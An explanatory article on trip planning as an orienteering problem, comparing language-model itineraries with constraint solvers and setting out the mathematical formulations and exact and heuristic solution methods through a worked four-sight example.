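# Checking language models' travel plans with constraint solvers

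## Trip planning by solver and by language model

Trip planning is the task of deciding which places to visit, in what order and at what times, within limits such as money, opening hours and the length of the day. Its name in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with making the best use of limited resources, is the tourist trip design problem. *A survey on algorithmic approaches for solving tourist trip design problems* (2014) lists distances between sights, the time each visit needs, opening days and hours, entrance fees and the weather among the factors a plan may have to take into account. More recently, travellers have begun to give the same task to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write a complete itinerary in ordinary prose. Operations research has exact methods for testing these itineraries.

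Even for a small trip, the choice of sights, their order and their times depend on one another, so they can't be decided in separate stages. Suppose a traveller has one day, four sights to choose from and a hotel to be back at by evening, and the best of the four is a museum across town that closes early. Going there first means crossing the town twice, and the second crossing may use up the hour that another sight needed. Leaving the museum out may free enough time for two lesser sights that are together worth more.

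A small change at one stop can also disrupt stops much later in the schedule. *Integrating public transportation in personalised electronic tourist guides* (Garcia, Vansteenwegen and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a tourist who just misses a bus. If there are four buses an hour, leaving one sight a minute late can mean reaching the next one fifteen minutes late, and the sight after that may be closed by the time the tourist arrives.

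### From a sport to a tourist guide

The mathematics of trip planning began with score orienteering, a sport in which competitors have a fixed amount of time to get from a start to a finish and collect points by visiting marked locations along the way, some worth more than others. Tsiligirides (1984), in *Heuristic Methods Applied to Orienteering*, noticed that this resembles the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. He derived a mathematical model and gave two approximate methods, which he said would find good routes but not necessarily optimal ones. Golden, Levy and Vohra (1987), in *The orienteering problem*, gave the problem its current name and presented an approximate method that did better than the earlier ones.

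*A survey of the orienteering problem* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains how that problem differs from the travelling salesman problem. The salesman must visit every city by as short a route as possible, whereas the orienteer has a fixed budget and must decide what to leave out. A tourist with a weekend in Rome faces the orienteer's problem.

Two extensions brought the model closer to a real holiday. *The orienteering problem with time windows* (1992), which dealt with distributing goods to customers, added limits on when each visit may take place. In *The team orienteering problem*, Chao, Golden and Wasil (1996) planned routes for several team members to maximise their combined score. The same model can represent a trip of several days if each team member's route is treated as one day.

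Researchers began applying orienteering models to tourism when handheld computers arrived. In *The Mobile Tourist Guide*, Vansteenwegen and Van Oudheusden (2007) observed that people planned holidays from web sites, magazines and guidebooks and then could not revise the plan on the spot when something changed. They proposed a handheld device that would revise it, and defined the tourist trip design problem, an extension of orienteering, to specify what the device had to compute. The devices of the time were limited. One that Garcia and colleagues reviewed could recalculate a route in under five seconds but handled only single days and a small number of sights. Another, P-Tour, took nearly ten seconds for twelve sights, and its users had to type in every place they were considering, with its visiting time, duration and value to them.

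That last requirement is hard to meet, because most people can't rate a cathedral and a lunch on the same scale. Garcia and colleagues describe how tourist office staff got round this by talking to the visitor. The staff worked out whether the person was interested in culture, romance or science, asked about time and money, and drew on their knowledge of the town. The early programs could do the staff's calculations, but someone else still had to talk to the visitor.

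### What a solver guarantees and what a language model knows

A solver is a program that searches for a plan satisfying formal constraints, and in some cases for the best such plan. Its input is a table of scores, durations, travel times and opening hours. Any plan it returns meets every constraint in the input. Given enough time, an exact solver also proves that no other plan scores higher, or that no plan meets the constraints. These guarantees cover only what is in the input. Ye and Lin (2026), who present *ROAM*, a planning system for Chinese cities, point out that somebody must specify the scores by hand and that a solver cannot use wishes that travellers express in their own words.

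Unlike a solver, a language model is trained on a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next. It writes an itinerary one short piece at a time, basing each piece on the request and everything written so far. Current models often reason at length in text before they answer, and they can look things up or run calculations, so the times may well be right. But nothing in this process guarantees that a traveler can get from the one o'clock entry to the two o'clock entry in time. In one test, three leading models from late 2025 produced 98 itineraries each, and none of the itineraries met every constraint.

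A language model can instead supply the kind of advice a tourist office gives. In *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning*, Zhai and Awasthi (2025), who helped build the Google Search system it describes, mention the best time of day to visit a scenic view and whether a restaurant suits children. They also give the example of a request for a weekend in New York with lots of lesser-known museums and no large crowds. With the model's suggestions, the system proposed places such as the New York Transit Museum. Using only search results, it included the Metropolitan Museum and the Guggenheim. One example chosen by the system's builders is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows a kind of mistake that checking a plan against opening hours would not catch.

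Ye and Lin offer three reasons why language models get the practical side of trip planning wrong. Famous sights appear together in text, so the model puts them on the same day even when they are far apart. It does not treat opening hours as binding, and it misses recent closures because they happened after its training. The first reason is plausible, but their experiment supports it only weakly. A model working alone produced routes with about as little travel per leg as their full system did (633 metres against 677, on a weighted measure). Ye and Lin attribute this to the model planning fewer stops.

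The third is the easiest to remedy. Google's *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search* describes a tool that draws on current flight and hotel data and on Google Maps. A planner without such a source can get basic facts wrong. Great Walks' *The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* recounts how Dana Yao and her husband climbed Mount Misen in Japan for the sunset, relying on ChatGPT for the time of the last ropeway down. ChatGPT gave 5:30 p.m., but the station had already closed when they came to descend, and they were stuck at the top. Better scheduling would not have fixed their plan, because the ropeway time it relied on was wrong.

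### Feasibility, quality and intent

An itinerary can be bad in three ways. It may be impossible to carry out, it may be feasible but worse than it could have been, or it may be an excellent answer to a request the traveller did not make.

Feasibility is the simplest criterion, because a plan either satisfies all the stated constraints or it doesn't. But the result depends on how the constraints are stated. Ye and Lin's definition accepts a visit if the traveller arrives by closing time, so arriving at 16:59 at a museum that closes at 17:00 counts as a success. *From Feasibility to Desirability* (Dev, Sen and colleagues, 2026) requires the whole visit to end before closing. The same itinerary could therefore be feasible for one research group and infeasible for the other, without either having made a mistake.

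A plan's quality is how high it scores on a stated measure, and how far that score falls below the best any feasible plan could reach. Intent is whether the constraints and the measure express what the traveller wanted. A feasible plan with a provably optimal score can still fail on intent.

There is fairly good evidence that an itinerary's measured quality can differ from how well it matches the traveller's intent. With an earlier version of their travel app, Dev and colleagues found that users often judged itineraries very differently even though the program had scored them about the same. They then collected 2,519 comparisons in which people chose between two complete, feasible itineraries from different planning programs. Predicting that people would choose the plan with more sights was right 52.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A formula fitted to the comparisons, using some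 twenty features such as travel time and the balance between days, was right 66.5% of the time. It could not have got much beyond 78%, because two people shown the same pair agreed only that often. So the obvious score misses part of what travellers want, and part of what they want varies from one traveller to the next.

Ye and Lin's main result is that their system fits 27.5 sights into a three-day plan, or about nine a day, while a model alone fits 19.3. This is an improvement on the measure they chose, and some travellers would be delighted, but the comparisons from the travel app give no reason to think that travellers in general would be.

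Unstated needs are harder still. In *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 800 planning tasks, many requests come from a particular type of traveller, such as an elderly or disabled one, and leave some of that traveller's requirements unstated. The strongest model tested, GPT-5.6, met those requirements in 46.3% of the tasks where they arose, but scored at least 86.7% on each of the other dimensions. Qi and colleagues make these requirements testable by giving each type of traveller a fixed list of facilities. This is sensible, but it treats all elderly travellers as wanting the same things, so even a model with a perfect score might not give a particular traveller the holiday she wanted.

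### Why checking is cheap and finding is not

A checker, which some papers call a verifier or critic, is a program that takes a finished plan and reports which constraints it breaks. Dev and colleagues describe the usual method, which checks a day in a single pass from morning to evening. For each stop, the checker starts from the time the last visit ended, then adds the travel time, any wait until the place opens, and the length of the visit. It then tests whether the result fits the opening hours and the traveller's day. A plan with twice as many stops takes about twice as long to check.

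Finding a plan is harder than checking one because there can be so many candidates. With four sights, there are 4 routes that visit one of them, 12 that visit two, 24 that visit three and 24 that visit all four. A person could check all 64 by hand. With ten sights, there are nearly ten million routes. With twenty, there are about 6.6 billion billion, and a computer checking a million routes a second would need about 210,000 years.

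A sensible program does not work through the whole list, but there may be no method that always avoids the explosion. *An Optimal Algorithm for the Orienteering Tour Problem* (Ramesh, Yoon and Karwan, 1992) notes from earlier work that orienteering is NP-hard. This means that a method for it whose running time grew only as some fixed power of the number of places could also be used to solve quickly every problem where a proposed answer is quick to check. Nobody knows such a method, and most specialists doubt that one exists.

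NP-hardness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so planning next Saturday in Lisbon may still be easy. Ramesh and colleagues mention NP-hardness and then give an exact algorithm, which discards whole groups of routes at a time by proving that none of them can beat the best route found so far. Shen and colleagues report that recent exact methods have solved cases with up to 7,397 places. Those cases had no opening hours, which complicate the problem because whether a route is feasible then depends on the arrival time at every stop. In the Google system of Zhai and Awasthi, a single day has few enough activities for the program to search all the possibilities. Dividing activities among several days is also a hard problem, and instead of trying every division, the program swaps activities between days as long as the plan keeps improving.

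One pass through a plan is enough to check whether it is feasible. But whether a better plan exists, or whether any plan could have succeeded when one fails, depends on all the candidate plans, so answering those questions requires a solver.

Language models have so far been uneven at doing the checking themselves. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a test of AI agents on geographic tasks, two of Google's Gemini models scored 97.1% at judging whether a trip was possible, but around 20% on most measures of the journey they then planned. Another model, Kimi K3, scored 16.0% at the judging. Judging whether a trip is possible also differs somewhat from finding the faults in a particular plan, which an ordinary program does without error if its data are right.

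### Three ways to combine them

In a hybrid system, a language model and a solver or checker each do part of the planning. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) describes several such systems, and they differ mainly in which component produces the final plan.

In the simplest arrangement, the model drafts an itinerary, a checker lists the constraints it breaks, and the model uses that list to revise the draft. This needs no solver or formal measure of plan quality, but the model may introduce a new fault while fixing another, and repeated revisions may never produce a feasible plan.

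Alternatively, the model can leave the planning to a solver. The model translates the traveller's request into variables, constraints and a measure to maximise, a step known as formalisation, and the solver finds the plan. Any plan it returns is certain to satisfy the formal version, but whether it satisfies the original request depends on the translation. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) lists the difficulty of extracting information accurately from ordinary language among the main weaknesses of planning by solver. If the model omits the traveller's request to avoid crowds, for example, the solver could return a plan that meets every formal constraint but starts at a crowded museum such as the Guggenheim.

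The remaining option is to let the model draft the plan and have an algorithm correct it, staying as close to the draft as opening hours and travel times allow. Zhai and Awasthi built such a system. When asked for art museums and panoramic views in San Francisco, their model chose good places, but its plan for one of the days required travelling right across the city. The algorithm regrouped the stops and kept the theme of the trip. This approach assumes that the draft already contains most of what the traveller wanted, including preferences nobody would have thought to write as constraints.

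## Stating a trip as a mathematical problem

Before a program can check, compute or correct a plan, someone has to state the trip in a form the program can calculate with. They list the places with their scores and opening hours, tabulate the travel times, and write down the inequalities that every workable plan satisfies. In *A systematic literature review for the tourist trip design problem*, Ruiz-Meza and Montoya-Torres (2022) found that researchers have most often started from the orienteering problem.

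### The four-sight day

An invented day trip is small enough to work through by hand. A traveller leaves her hotel at 09:00, must be back by 15:00, and has four sights to choose from. Times are measured in minutes after 09:00, so she leaves at 0 and must be back by 360.

| Sight | Visit must start | Stay | Score | To hotel (H) | To M | To T | To K | To G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum (M) | 60 to 240 | 120 | 50 | 20 | – | 25 | 15 | 30 |
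| Tower (T) | 0 to 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 25 | – | 30 | 40 |
| Market (K) | 0 to 180 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 | – | 20 |
| Garden (G) | 180 to 300 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 40 | 20 | – |

A visit's time window is the interval in which it must start. The museum's window runs from 10:00 to 13:00. If the museum closes at 15:00, a two-hour visit that starts by 13:00 will end by closing time. A time window can therefore require only that a visit start during opening hours, or that it also end during them.

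### Score, route and time limit

Shen and colleagues write the orienteering problem as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. The places are numbered from 1 to $n$. Place 1 is the hotel in the morning and place $n$ is the same hotel in the evening, so the four-sight day has $n = 6$. For each pair of places $i$ and $j$, $X_{ij}$ is 1 if the traveller goes straight from $i$ to $j$ and 0 if she doesn't. In the plan T-M-G, four of these variables are 1: those for hotel to tower, tower to museum, museum to garden and garden to hotel.

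The aim is to make the total score as large as possible:

$$\max \sum_{i=2}^{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} S_i X_{ij}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of place $i$. The traveler leaves each visited sight exactly once, so adding up the scores of the places she leaves counts each visited sight once.

$$\sum_{j=2}^{n} X_{1j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} X_{in} = 1$$

She sets out from the hotel once and returns to it once.

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} X_{ik} = \sum_{j=2}^{n} X_{kj} \le 1 \qquad (k = 2,\dots,n-1)$$

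At every sight $k$, arrivals equal departures, and there is at most one of each. A sight she skips has none.

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\sum_{j=2}^{n} t_{ij} X_{ij} \le T_{\max}$$

The travel times $t_{ij}$ along the route must add up to no more than the limit $T_{\max}$. Guastalla, Aringhieri and Hosteins (2024) point out in *The Team Orienteering Problem with Service Times and Mandatory & Incompatible Nodes* that the original problem does not include visiting time. The simplest way to include it for a tourist is to add the time spent at each sight to the travel time of any journey that leaves it. T-M-G then takes 350 minutes, with 110 for travel and 240 for visits.

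These conditions still admit an absurd plan. Send the traveller from the hotel to the market and back, and separately let the museum lead to the garden and the garden back to the museum. Each sight has one arrival and one departure, the total comes to 330 minutes and the score to 115, but she never gets to the museum or the garden. To rule out such detached loops, the program gives each place a position $U_i$ in the route:

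$$2 \le U_i \le n, \qquad U_i - U_j + 1 \le (n-1)(1 - X_{ij}) \qquad (i,j = 2,\dots,n)$$

If she goes from $i$ to $j$, the right-hand side is zero and $j$ must come later than $i$. If she doesn't, the right-hand side is $n-1$, which is large enough for the inequality to hold whatever the positions are. The loop above would need the museum to come before the garden and the garden before the museum, so the inequalities rule it out.

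### Arrival times and opening hours

Opening hours need a clock. Let $W_i$ be the time at which the visit to place $i$ starts, $d_i$ the stay, and $O_i$ and $C_i$ the two ends of the time window. Starting times can be any number while the $X_{ij}$ stay at 0 or 1, and with this mixture the model becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Marzal and Sebastia, in *Team Orienteering Problem with Time Windows and Variable Profit*, link the starting times like this, here for a single day:

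$$O_i \le W_i \le C_i, \qquad W_i + d_i + t_{ij} - W_j \le L(1 - X_{ij})$$

When the traveller goes from $i$ to $j$, the right-hand side is zero, so the visit to $j$ can't start until she has finished her visit to $i$ and travelled to $j$. When she doesn't, the constant $L$ is large enough that the condition always holds (400 is enough for the four-sight day). The limit on the day becomes $W_n - W_1 \le T_{\max}$. $W_j$ can be later than her arrival, so the model allows waiting. If she arrives at time $a_j$, she waits $\max(0, O_j - a_j)$. The position variables are no longer needed, because a detached loop would require some visit to start after itself.

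The order M-T-G, which puts the highest score first, fails. She reaches the museum at 20, waits until 60, leaves at 180 and gets to the tower at 205, after its last start time of 90. Even without the wait, she would have reached the tower too late, at 165.

T-M-G has the same three sights in a different order. She visits the tower from 30 to 90, the museum from 115 to 235, and the garden from 265 to 325. She is back at the hotel at 350 with a score of 120, the best possible for this day.

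Small mistakes in the formulas can have large effects. The survey by Shen and colleagues omits the stay $d_i$ from the linking condition, which is harmless if the travel times already include it. With the table above, that condition would give start times of 60 for the museum, 85 for the tower and 180 for the garden, so M-T-G would pass, with room for the market before the museum. A solver would then return a plan with all four sights and a score of 145, and correctly prove it optimal for the formulas it was given.

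A trip of several days needs a separate route for each day $p$, and a variable $Y_{ip}$ that is 1 if the traveller visits place $i$ on that day. This is the team orienteering problem with time windows. The objective becomes the sum of $S_i Y_{ip}$ over all days and places, and the condition $\sum_p Y_{kp} \le 1$ means that each place's score counts at most once during the trip. If a museum closes on Mondays, its time window also needs a day index. Singapore Management University's *oplib orienteering problem library* describes another version, used for trips in Singapore, in which each day has its own starting point, end point and length.

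Adding days to a trip makes it much harder to solve exactly. Shen and colleagues report that one of the better exact methods for several routes is practical only for fewer than about 100 places, even when opening hours are ignored, whereas the best method for a single route has handled thousands.

### Buses and timetables

With public transport, the travel time $t_{ij}$ is no longer fixed, because a traveller who just misses a bus has to wait for the next one. If one of the journeys in T-M-G is by a bus that runs every fifteen minutes, the traveller could get back at 365 instead of 350, which is after the deadline.

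Garcia and colleagues avoided this problem for San Sebastián. They calculated the travel time between each pair of sights for departures a minute apart, took the average, and planned the trip as if the averages were fixed. Then they replaced the averages with the real times, moved visits earlier or later to match, and dropped any that no longer fitted. Only one of their 28 test cases lost any visits. They attribute this to the frequent buses, so the same shortcut would be risky in a place with three buses a day.

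Planning a theme park visit is a similar problem, since the time it takes to get from one place to the next also varies over the day. Researchers at Singapore Management University wrote an exact model for two parks in Asia, but a commercial solver had so much difficulty with it that they turned to approximate methods.

### Fees, favourites and forbidden pairs

Many of a traveller's other wishes concern only which places the trip includes. For a one-day trip, $Y_i$ is 1 if she visits place $i$, and each wish takes one short inequality:

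| Wish | Condition |
|---|---|
| Entrance fees $f_i$ within a budget $B$ | $\sum_i f_i Y_i \le B$ |
| No more than two churches | $\sum_{i \in \text{churches}} Y_i \le 2$ |
| At least one park | $\sum_{i \in \text{parks}} Y_i \ge 1$ |
| The museum is a must | $Y_M = 1$ |
| Not both $u$ and $v$ | $Y_u + Y_v \le 1$ |
| If $u$, then also $v$ | $Y_u \le Y_v$ |

*A Branch-And-Check Solution Method for a Tourist Trip Design Problem* (Vu, Kergosien and colleagues, 2019) combines most of these with time windows and ordering rules, such as seeing $u$ before $v$ if the trip includes both. An ordering rule can be enough to rule out a combination of sights. In the four-sight day, requiring the museum before the tower would rule out visiting both, because the museum visit can't end before 180.

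Conditions that are easy to write can still make the problem hard to solve. Vu and colleagues ran a leading commercial solver for an hour on 37 test cases and were left with an average gap of 36%. The gap is the difference between the score of the best plan found and the highest score the solver has not yet ruled out. The plans may therefore have been closer to the best possible than 36%, but a traveller who waited the hour would not have known how close. Solvers have improved since 2019.

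Mandatory visits can make it hard to find any feasible plan. In the basic problem, staying at the hotel all day is feasible, though poor. Once some visits are mandatory, there may be no feasible plan, and determining whether one exists can be as hard as finding the best one. Guastalla and colleagues prove this for trips that also forbid some direct journeys. They start from the Hamiltonian path problem, which is to decide whether a route along a given set of roads can pass through every place exactly once. They turn it into a trip on which every place is mandatory, visits and journeys take no time, the time limit is zero, and the traveller may not go directly between places that no road joins. A feasible trip exists exactly when such a route does. Because the Hamiltonian path problem is NP-hard, finding a feasible trip is too.

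Mandatory visits can have this effect even if every direct journey is allowed. If every sight must be visited, deciding whether a round trip through all of them fits into the day is again the travelling salesman problem.

### Meals, tickets and hotels

A model can include lunch as a visit to a restaurant with a time window around midday. But few travellers would reject a day's plan because lunch was at half past two, so some models allow lunch outside the preferred hour and apply a penalty. Baioletti, Fagiolo and Santucci do this for the Italian city of Perugia in *Optimizing Tourist Trip Design for Urban Sustainability*. In their simulations, a tourist's scores for all the places in the city add up to 100, and a plan without the lunch she asked for loses 50 points. The researchers chose that penalty themselves, and a different one would give different plans.

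Their model also covers museums that sell timed tickets. It divides the opening hours into turns, each as long as one visit, and visitors can enter only at the start of a turn that still has places. If the museum in the four-sight day worked this way, with entries at 60 and 180, T-M-G would no longer be feasible. The traveller would arrive at 115, wait until 180 and reach the garden at 330, half an hour after its last start.

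If the traveller hasn't chosen a hotel, the program has to decide where each day begins and ends, and it can't plan the days separately because each night's hotel is the next day's starting point. *To the Globe (TTG)* (2024) uses a different kind of model, which divides the whole trip into time slots and has a yes-or-no variable for each place in each slot, along with others for sleeping and for booking each hotel and flight. The traveller must be in exactly one place in every slot, can't change place without a travel event, and must get a minimum amount of sleep. These rules are easy to state in slots, but making the slots shorter so that times are more precise adds many variables. With quarter-hour slots and every journey rounded up, T-M-G would get back at exactly 360.

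The length of a visit can also be a choice. Marzal and Sebastia give each place a shortest and a longest stay, and the score rises with every minute between the two. They could solve only small cases exactly, so they used an approximate method on 56 standard test cases. For a single route, fixing every stay at its shortest produced about 24 visits. Letting the program choose the stays produced about 13 visits and a 27% higher score, but always staying as long as possible did nearly as well. That is to be expected, because their formula counts the last minute in a place as much as the first. *Optimal Tourist Problem and Anytime Planning of Trip Itineraries* (2014) does set a maximum reward for each place.

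### Where the scores come from

All these models take the scores as input. In the Perugia model, the tourist rates each place from 0 to 100, which is reasonable for a dozen places but would be tedious for two hundred. Guastalla and colleagues describe a system that uses geotagged photographs of earlier trips instead of asking for ratings. It estimates each place's popularity from the photographs and infers a person's interests from how long they stayed at each kind of sight.

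Other planners calculate scores from online reviews. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embark Now*, a planner tested on Beijing and Tianjin, use

$$\text{score} = r \cdot \log_2(N + 1) \cdot \text{sim}$$

where $r$ is the average rating and $N$ the number of ratings. The last factor measures how closely the place's description resembles those of the places the traveller has named. To calculate it, a language model turns each description into a list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar lists.

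The logarithm gives sights with very few ratings a lower score because their averages mean little, but it also favours famous places. Leaving similarity aside, a sight rated 4.5 by 1,023 people scores 45, and one rated 4.9 by 31 people scores 24.5. A traveller who asked for lesser-known museums could easily get famous ones instead. The similarity factor has a weakness too, because the planner averages the lists of all the places she named. If she names an aquarium and an opera house, the average may not resemble either.

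*Embark Now* reports total scores at least 4.52% higher than those of rival methods in one city and 11.09% higher in the other. How much travellers would benefit depends on whether the scores reflect their tastes. Language models can also estimate scores directly from a traveller's request, but those estimates contain errors too.

Planning for a group also requires merging its members' scores. Alatiyyah (2025), in *A novel group tour trip recommender model for personalized travel systems*, lists eleven ways to do this, which can rank places differently. Suppose one member of a couple gives the museum 100 and the other gives it 0, while both give the garden 40. The museum scores higher on average, 50 to 40, but the garden scores higher under the "least misery" rule, 40 to 0, because that rule takes the lowest rating in the group. Once the scores are merged, planning for the group is no harder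 than planning for one person. Alatiyyah also lets the group split up for part of the trip, which can please more of its members but gives the program many more plans to search.

### What one number per place leaves out

Adding up scores assumes that each place is worth the same whatever else is in the plan. Sadallah (2026), in *Exploration Space Theory*, objects that some visits give meaning to others. For example, a tour of a city's artisanal food producers means more to someone who has already been to its central market. Sadallah proposes a formal theory of such dependencies and has not yet tested it on travellers, but the observation is plausible. A rule that the market must come before the tour captures only part of it, because the rule can't express that the tour is still worth something, though less, without the market.

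A place can also be worth less when the traveller has already seen similar ones. The third baroque church of the day, for example, is rarely worth as much as the first. Martin, Panadero and Juan (2026), in *An agile optimization algorithm for the tourist trip design problem*, deal with this by requiring the trip to include at least one place of every type the traveller specifies. This guarantees some variety, but a third church still counts as much as the first.

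Scores attached to places also leave out everything that happens between them. *A novel user-centric happiness model for personalized tour recommendations* criticises existing planners for treating waiting and travel as fixed amounts of time that don't affect the traveller's satisfaction. In the four-sight day, the plan K-M-G, which replaces the tower with the market, scores 115, five points less than T-M-G. But it involves 25 minutes less travel and gets the traveller back to her hotel 25 minutes sooner. The model ranks T-M-G higher because it gives those 25 minutes no value, and plenty of people would choose the other plan. The scores are also close enough that K-M-G would have won if she had rated the tower 24 instead of 30, and few people could say confidently which of those numbers a tower deserves.

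## Computing the best plan to compare against

Measuring how far a plan falls short requires knowing the best possible score, or at least bounds on it. The score of any feasible plan is a lower bound, because the best plan scores at least as much. An upper bound is harder to get, because it requires showing that no feasible plan can score higher. A feasible plan whose score equals the upper bound is optimal.

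For the four-sight day, visiting all four sights takes 300 minutes, which leaves 60 for travel. A route through all four has five legs, and even the five shortest legs in the table add up to 95 minutes, so any plan must leave out at least one sight. The four scores add up to 145 and the lowest is 25, so no plan can score more than 120, which is what T-M-G scores.

A traveller who always goes to the highest-scoring sight still within reach does worse. She starts with the museum, waits for it to open and leaves at 180, too late for the tower or the market, so she can add only the garden. Her plan, M-G, scores 90, an optimality gap of 25%. Her rule is a heuristic, a procedure that produces plans without proving anything about the ones it didn't try. Exact methods also prove that no other plan scores higher, and for larger trips a computer has to find that proof.

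### Branch-and-cut

Branch-and-cut first solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which every yes-or-no variable can take any value from 0 to 1, so a plan could include half a market. A computer can solve this version quickly. The relaxed version still allows every real plan, so its best score is an upper bound on the best real plan's score.

Vu, Kergosien and colleagues (2020), in *A Branch-and-Check Approach for the Tourist Trip Design Problem with Rich Constraints*, use an inequality that shows how this works. Each sight in a plan takes up its stay plus at least the shortest leg leading out of it. In the four-sight day that comes to 135 minutes for the museum, 85 for the tower, 75 for the market and 80 for the garden. Leaving the hotel takes at least 15 minutes, so

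$$135Y_M + 85Y_T + 75Y_K + 80Y_G \le 345$$

Visiting all four sights would take 375 minutes, which is 30 too many. The market earns the fewest points per minute, so the relaxed solution cuts the market visit from 75 minutes to 45, three-fifths of its full length, for a total score of 135.

The program can now branch, which means splitting the problem into one where the traveller skips the market and one where she visits it. Without the market the bound is 120. With it, the relaxed solution gives up part of the tower instead and the bound is still 134.4, so the program has to split again. Alternatively, it can add a cut, an inequality that every real plan satisfies but the fractional one doesn't. Since the four sights together take too long, every real plan satisfies

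$$Y_M + Y_T + Y_K + Y_G \le 3$$

The fractional plan adds up to 3.6. With this cut the bound drops to 120 at once, and there is no need to branch.

Kobeaga, Merino and Lozano (2020), in *A revisited branch-and-cut algorithm for large-scale orienteering problems*, apply the same idea to thousands of places without opening hours. Their program first finds a decent plan with a heuristic. It then solves a relaxed problem with only the journeys between near neighbours and a few of the constraints, adds inequalities that the solution violates, and solves again. Before relying on a bound, it checks whether any omitted journey could raise the score. When it can't find more violated inequalities, it branches on a journey whose value in the relaxed solution is close to one half. It abandons a branch once its bound is no better than the score of the best plan so far.

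Some of their cuts use that best plan. Suppose the program already has K-M-G, which is worth 115. It can require every further plan to include the tower, because the other three sights together are worth only 115. This rules out many feasible plans, but none worth more than 115.

Vu and colleagues use a method called branch-and-check, which divides the work between two programs. The first selects a set of sights without considering time, and the second searches for a route that fits them into the day. In this example, the first program would select all four sights and the second would find no route that fits. The cut above would then be added to the first program, which would select the museum, tower and garden instead. Vu and colleagues built the method, which is exact, as a benchmark for the faster heuristics they intended to use in a planner for the Loire valley.

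Opening hours can make the bounds from a relaxed problem very weak. The condition that links starting times has $L(1 - X_{ij})$ on its right-hand side, with $L = 400$ for this day. If the relaxed solution sets $X_{MG}$ to one half, the condition allows the garden visit to start 50 minutes before the museum visit it should follow. Because the timing is enforced so loosely, the relaxed score can be far higher than any real plan's.

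### Labelling and column generation

For trips with opening hours, Shen and colleagues find that exact methods tend to rely on labelling instead. A labelling program extends partial routes one sight at a time and records each route's last sight, time, score and the sights already used. It drops a route as soon as the traveller would arrive too late. K-T fails because she reaches the tower at 105, so the program never builds the longer routes that begin with K-T. This leaves 14 of the 64 possible routes through the four sights.

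With more sights, too many feasible routes remain, so the program must discard some of those as well. T-G and K-G both leave the garden at 240, when it is too late to visit any other sight. T-G has 70 points and K-G has 65, so the program can discard K-G. In general, it can discard a partial route if another route ending at the same sight finishes no later, scores no less and can still be extended in every way the discarded one could.

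A trip of several days calls for column generation, which treats each complete one-day route as a single yes-or-no choice, called a column. The program chooses at most one route per day and counts no sight twice. There are too many routes to list, so it starts with a few and solves a relaxed version of the choice among them. The solution gives each sight and each day a dual value, which measures how much the current selection depends on it. A labelling search then looks for a new route whose score exceeds the sum of the dual values for its day and sights.

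Suppose the traveller has two days like the four-sight day, and the program starts with T-M-G and K-M-G. The plan can include only one of them, because both visit the museum. The program picks T-M-G, and one valid set of prices is 120 for the museum and 0 for everything else. The market alone scores 25 and has a price of 0, so the program adds it as a route for the second day. That brings the total to 145, which is every point available. On a larger trip, the program keeps adding routes until no route's score exceeds its total price. The relaxed score is then an upper bound over all routes, including those the program never generated. If the solution contains fractions of routes, the program branches.

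*Design of diversified package tours for the digital travel industry*, by Zhao and Alfandari, combines column generation with cuts to plan a set of package tours for an online travel agency and controls how much the tours differ. Shen and colleagues report that Peng and colleagues used a similar combination to solve standard test cases more than six times as fast as the best earlier exact methods.

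### Constraint programming

Constraint programming works directly on the visits' starting times. Each visit has a range of possible times, and the solver removes any that a constraint rules out. It branches only when it can remove no more.

To test whether T-M-G is optimal, the program looks for a plan that scores more than 120. Such a plan must contain all four sights, since leaving out even the market brings the score down to 120. The museum can't come before the tower or the market, because the museum visit ends at 180 at the earliest and she would then reach either one too late. The market can't come before the tower, and no sight can come after the garden. That leaves only the order T-K-M-G. The tower visit then starts at 30 at the earliest, the market at 120, the museum at 195 and the garden at 345, which is 45 minutes after its last permitted start. So no plan scores more than 120,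 and the program has shown this without branching.

This worked because the time windows fixed the order. If every sight were open all day, far more orders would be possible and the program would have to branch. According to Shen and colleagues, Gedik and colleagues used constraint programming to find 119 new best-known plans for standard test cases with time windows, but proved optimality for only two cases where it had not been proved before.

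### Iterated local search

A traveller whose plans have just changed won't wait an hour for proof that a new plan is optimal. Vansteenwegen, Souffriau and colleagues introduced a fast heuristic for this situation in *Iterated local search for the team orienteering problem with time windows* (2009). *SAILS* (2015) describes it as deterministic, with only two operations, one that inserts visits and one that removes some so that the search can continue.

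The insertion step is fast because it doesn't recalculate the whole day for every possibility. Buijs (2015), in *Implementation of an iterated local search heuristic for the team orienteering problem*, sets out the bookkeeping. For each stop $i$ in the plan, the program stores the waiting time, $\text{Wait}_i$, and the longest delay that the stop can absorb without making it or any later stop infeasible:

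$$\text{MaxShift}_i = \min(C_i - W_i,\ \text{Wait}_{i+1} + \text{MaxShift}_{i+1})$$

Inserting a visit $j$ between stops $i$ and $k$ uses up

$$\text{Shift}_j = t_{ij} + \text{Wait}_j + d_j + t_{jk} - t_{ik}$$

The insertion works if $j$ starts within its own time window and $\text{Shift}_j \le \text{Wait}_k + \text{MaxShift}_k$. The second condition takes a single comparison, however many stops come later. Technician scheduling uses the same technique, which *Enhanced Iterated local search for the technician routing and scheduling problem* (2023) calls forward time slack.

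For M-G, the plan where the traveller's simple rule got stuck, the stored values are:

| Stop | Arrival | Wait | Start | MaxShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 20 | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Garden | 210 | 0 | 210 | 65 |
| Hotel | 295 | 0 | 295 | 65 |

Adding the tower before the museum takes 30 + 60 + 25 − 20 = 95 minutes. The plan has a 40-minute wait before the museum, and the museum visit can start up to 65 minutes later, so 105 minutes are available and the tower fits. The museum visit moves from minute 60 to minute 115, and the plan becomes T-M-G. Every stop now has a MaxShift of 10 minutes. Adding the market before the tower would take 15 + 60 + 30 − 30 = 75 minutes, and adding it anywhere else would take at least 65, so the program rejects every position for the market.

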